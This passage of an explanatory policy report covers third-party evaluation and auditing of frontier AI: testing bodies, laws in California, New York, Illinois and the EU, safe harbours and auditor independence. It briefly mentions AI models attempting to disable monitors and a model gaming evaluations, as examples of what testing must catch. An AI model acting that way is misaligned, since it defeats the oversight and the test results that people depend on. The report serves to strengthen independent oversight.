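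Under the May proposal, a developer would submit its model to a testing body at least a week before release and name the benchmarks it wanted. The testers would use a standard harness, plus the developer's own if the developer asked, and publish the results on release day. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, but the body would not depend on any single funder, and no AI company would have a board seat. Until the body existed, companies could agree on common methods and publish a joint report on their current and older models.

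The proposal is based on accounting standards, which require companies to calculate their figures in the same way, and on Euro NCAP, which has given cars independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers don't have to take part in Euro NCAP, but many do because good ratings sell cars. AI companies might join a testing scheme for similar reasons, especially if large customers refused to buy untested models.

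The comparison with cars is imperfect because training a model on a benchmark's answers can raise its score without making it better at anything else, whereas redesigning a car to do well in a crash test should make it safer in that kind of crash. The shared body would therefore need private tasks. It should also choose some of the benchmarks itself, because a developer that names all of them can leave out those on which its model does badly.

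### From access to evidence

After AI companies promised to give evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to ensure that the results would be useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still produce nothing that others can check. For example, others cannot check much of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

Giving an evaluator access is more likely to produce evidence if the company first makes a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, an evaluator can test the claim "Our monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to disable it" by making 200 attempts and reporting how many the monitor missed, while "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague to test. The evaluator has to choose the attempts, because a company could pick ones that its monitor was sure to catch.

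Even good evidence may not change what companies do. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, but only one led to binding action.

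These figures probably understate how often companies respond, because the study counted only public responses that companies explicitly linked to the finding, and developers may fix some problems quietly. But even if they had quietly fixed half of the 154 significant findings, 77 would still have had no adequate response. A contract could set a deadline for the company to fix the problem or explain publicly why it won't, and could include payment for the evaluator to test the fix.

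### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois now require large AI developers to explain how they manage serious risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes these laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois audits.

| Rules | Start | Main duties | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but don't have to use any |
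| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | Required of signatories, with exceptions |

The New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $65 billion, takes in that much in about eight minutes. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

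The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators before releasing the most powerful models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. One company might give evaluators a few days with the finished model, another might give them months with a version that has no safeguards, and both could say they had complied.

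None of these rules requires a company to let outsiders check its ordinary capability scores or its forecasts. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security risks. The California and New York laws fully cover only information security, and partly cover the other two. A capability score matters under these rules when it is evidence of danger, such as a high score on a hacking test.

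SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a developer that concealed its model's ability to help make a biological weapon, but probably not to one that exaggerated its model's ability in mathematics. General laws against misleading investors or customers might cover the exaggeration, but they don't give outsiders access to check the claim in advance.

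Governments may already be able to get that access when they buy AI. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy supports continuing evaluation of AI systems. An agency could therefore make a contract depend on how well a model does the agency's own work. Requirements may also extend beyond procurement. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

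### What companies could change without a law

AI companies could publish the settings used to produce every score and keep old models available to evaluators for a fixed period. Neither change would reveal much to competitors. Companies could also change two kinds of contract that now restrict testing.

The first is the terms of service that ordinary users accept. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it to, which may break these terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that researchers need accounts, which the company can restrict, and that many companies block requests that might expose safety problems.

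Companies could offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Signatories to the EU code already promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, including reporting weaknesses responsibly. Brundage and colleagues would also limit protection to testers who follow established good practice, so that criminals couldn't excuse an attack by calling it research. A company still needs to know who is testing, but it could register researchers without first approving their questions.

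The second kind is a private agreement between the company and an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that these agreements are usually confidential and negotiated case by case, and that sometimes even the evaluator's identity is secret. A reader of a favourable report can't tell whether the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out better terms. Evaluators would have full editorial control, access like that of senior employees and protection from retaliation. The company would have a limited time to request redactions, and could request them only to protect intellectual property, privacy, security, customers' information or public safety.

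The exception for intellectual property is so broad that Anthropic could have used it to justify many of its redactions to METR's assessment. A contract could also make redactions expire, perhaps after a year, because AI research methods lose much of their commercial value as rivals catch up. Readers could then check the original conclusions, though too late to affect decisions about that model.

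### Objections to outside testing

A weak audit can be worse than none if people trust it too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability, and the company might then advertise its model as "independently audited". Cotra doubts that researchers can yet measure the risk of losing control of AI, and says a model's training may have taught it to game the existing tests.

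Brundage and colleagues partly address this by having auditors state their level of assurance, list their assumptions and withdraw their conclusions when the system changes significantly. That helps careful readers, but auditors still need a reliable method of measurement. Where none exists, evaluators should publish their evidence and uncertainty without giving a pass or fail.

Auditors may also become too close to the companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Possible acquisitions can complicate these ties further. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

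Stricter rules could fix much of this. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which people can't move between the company and its evaluators. Even with disclosure, an evaluator may still hope that the company will invite it back. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay below 15%, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, more than the number of companies in the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

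A related worry is that the same small group will write the rules and get the work. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organisations now have agreements with OpenAI. Some overlap is unavoidable while so few people know how to do this work, and their knowledge probably improved the proposal. But an accreditation scheme should publish its criteria, accept applications from anyone and give reasons for rejections. Safe harbours would also let outside researchers keep testing public models and challenge the group's findings.

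Companies reasonably fear losing trade secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testing has to protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's private questions. A sealed computing environment can run the questions on the model and release only the agreed results. Google DeepMind began piloting this approach in August 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

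This technology suits benchmarks better than investigations, because an evaluator who wants to know why a company ignored a warning has to read messages and talk to staff. Companies already handle a similar problem during mergers by letting a small "clean team" read the secrets and keeping its members out of decisions where they could misuse them.

Audits could also favour large companies. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would cost a company earning $500 million a year about 0.1% of its revenue, but would cost one earning $5 million 6% to 12%. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* adds that a safety review can gradually become a licensing regime, and waiting for approval is harder for a start-up than for a large company.

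Revenue thresholds protect small developers, but they also exempt some powerful models. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below New York's threshold, yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2026. Outsiders can download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's permission. If a company that small kept a similarly powerful model closed, the New York law wouldn't require it to publish a safety framework.
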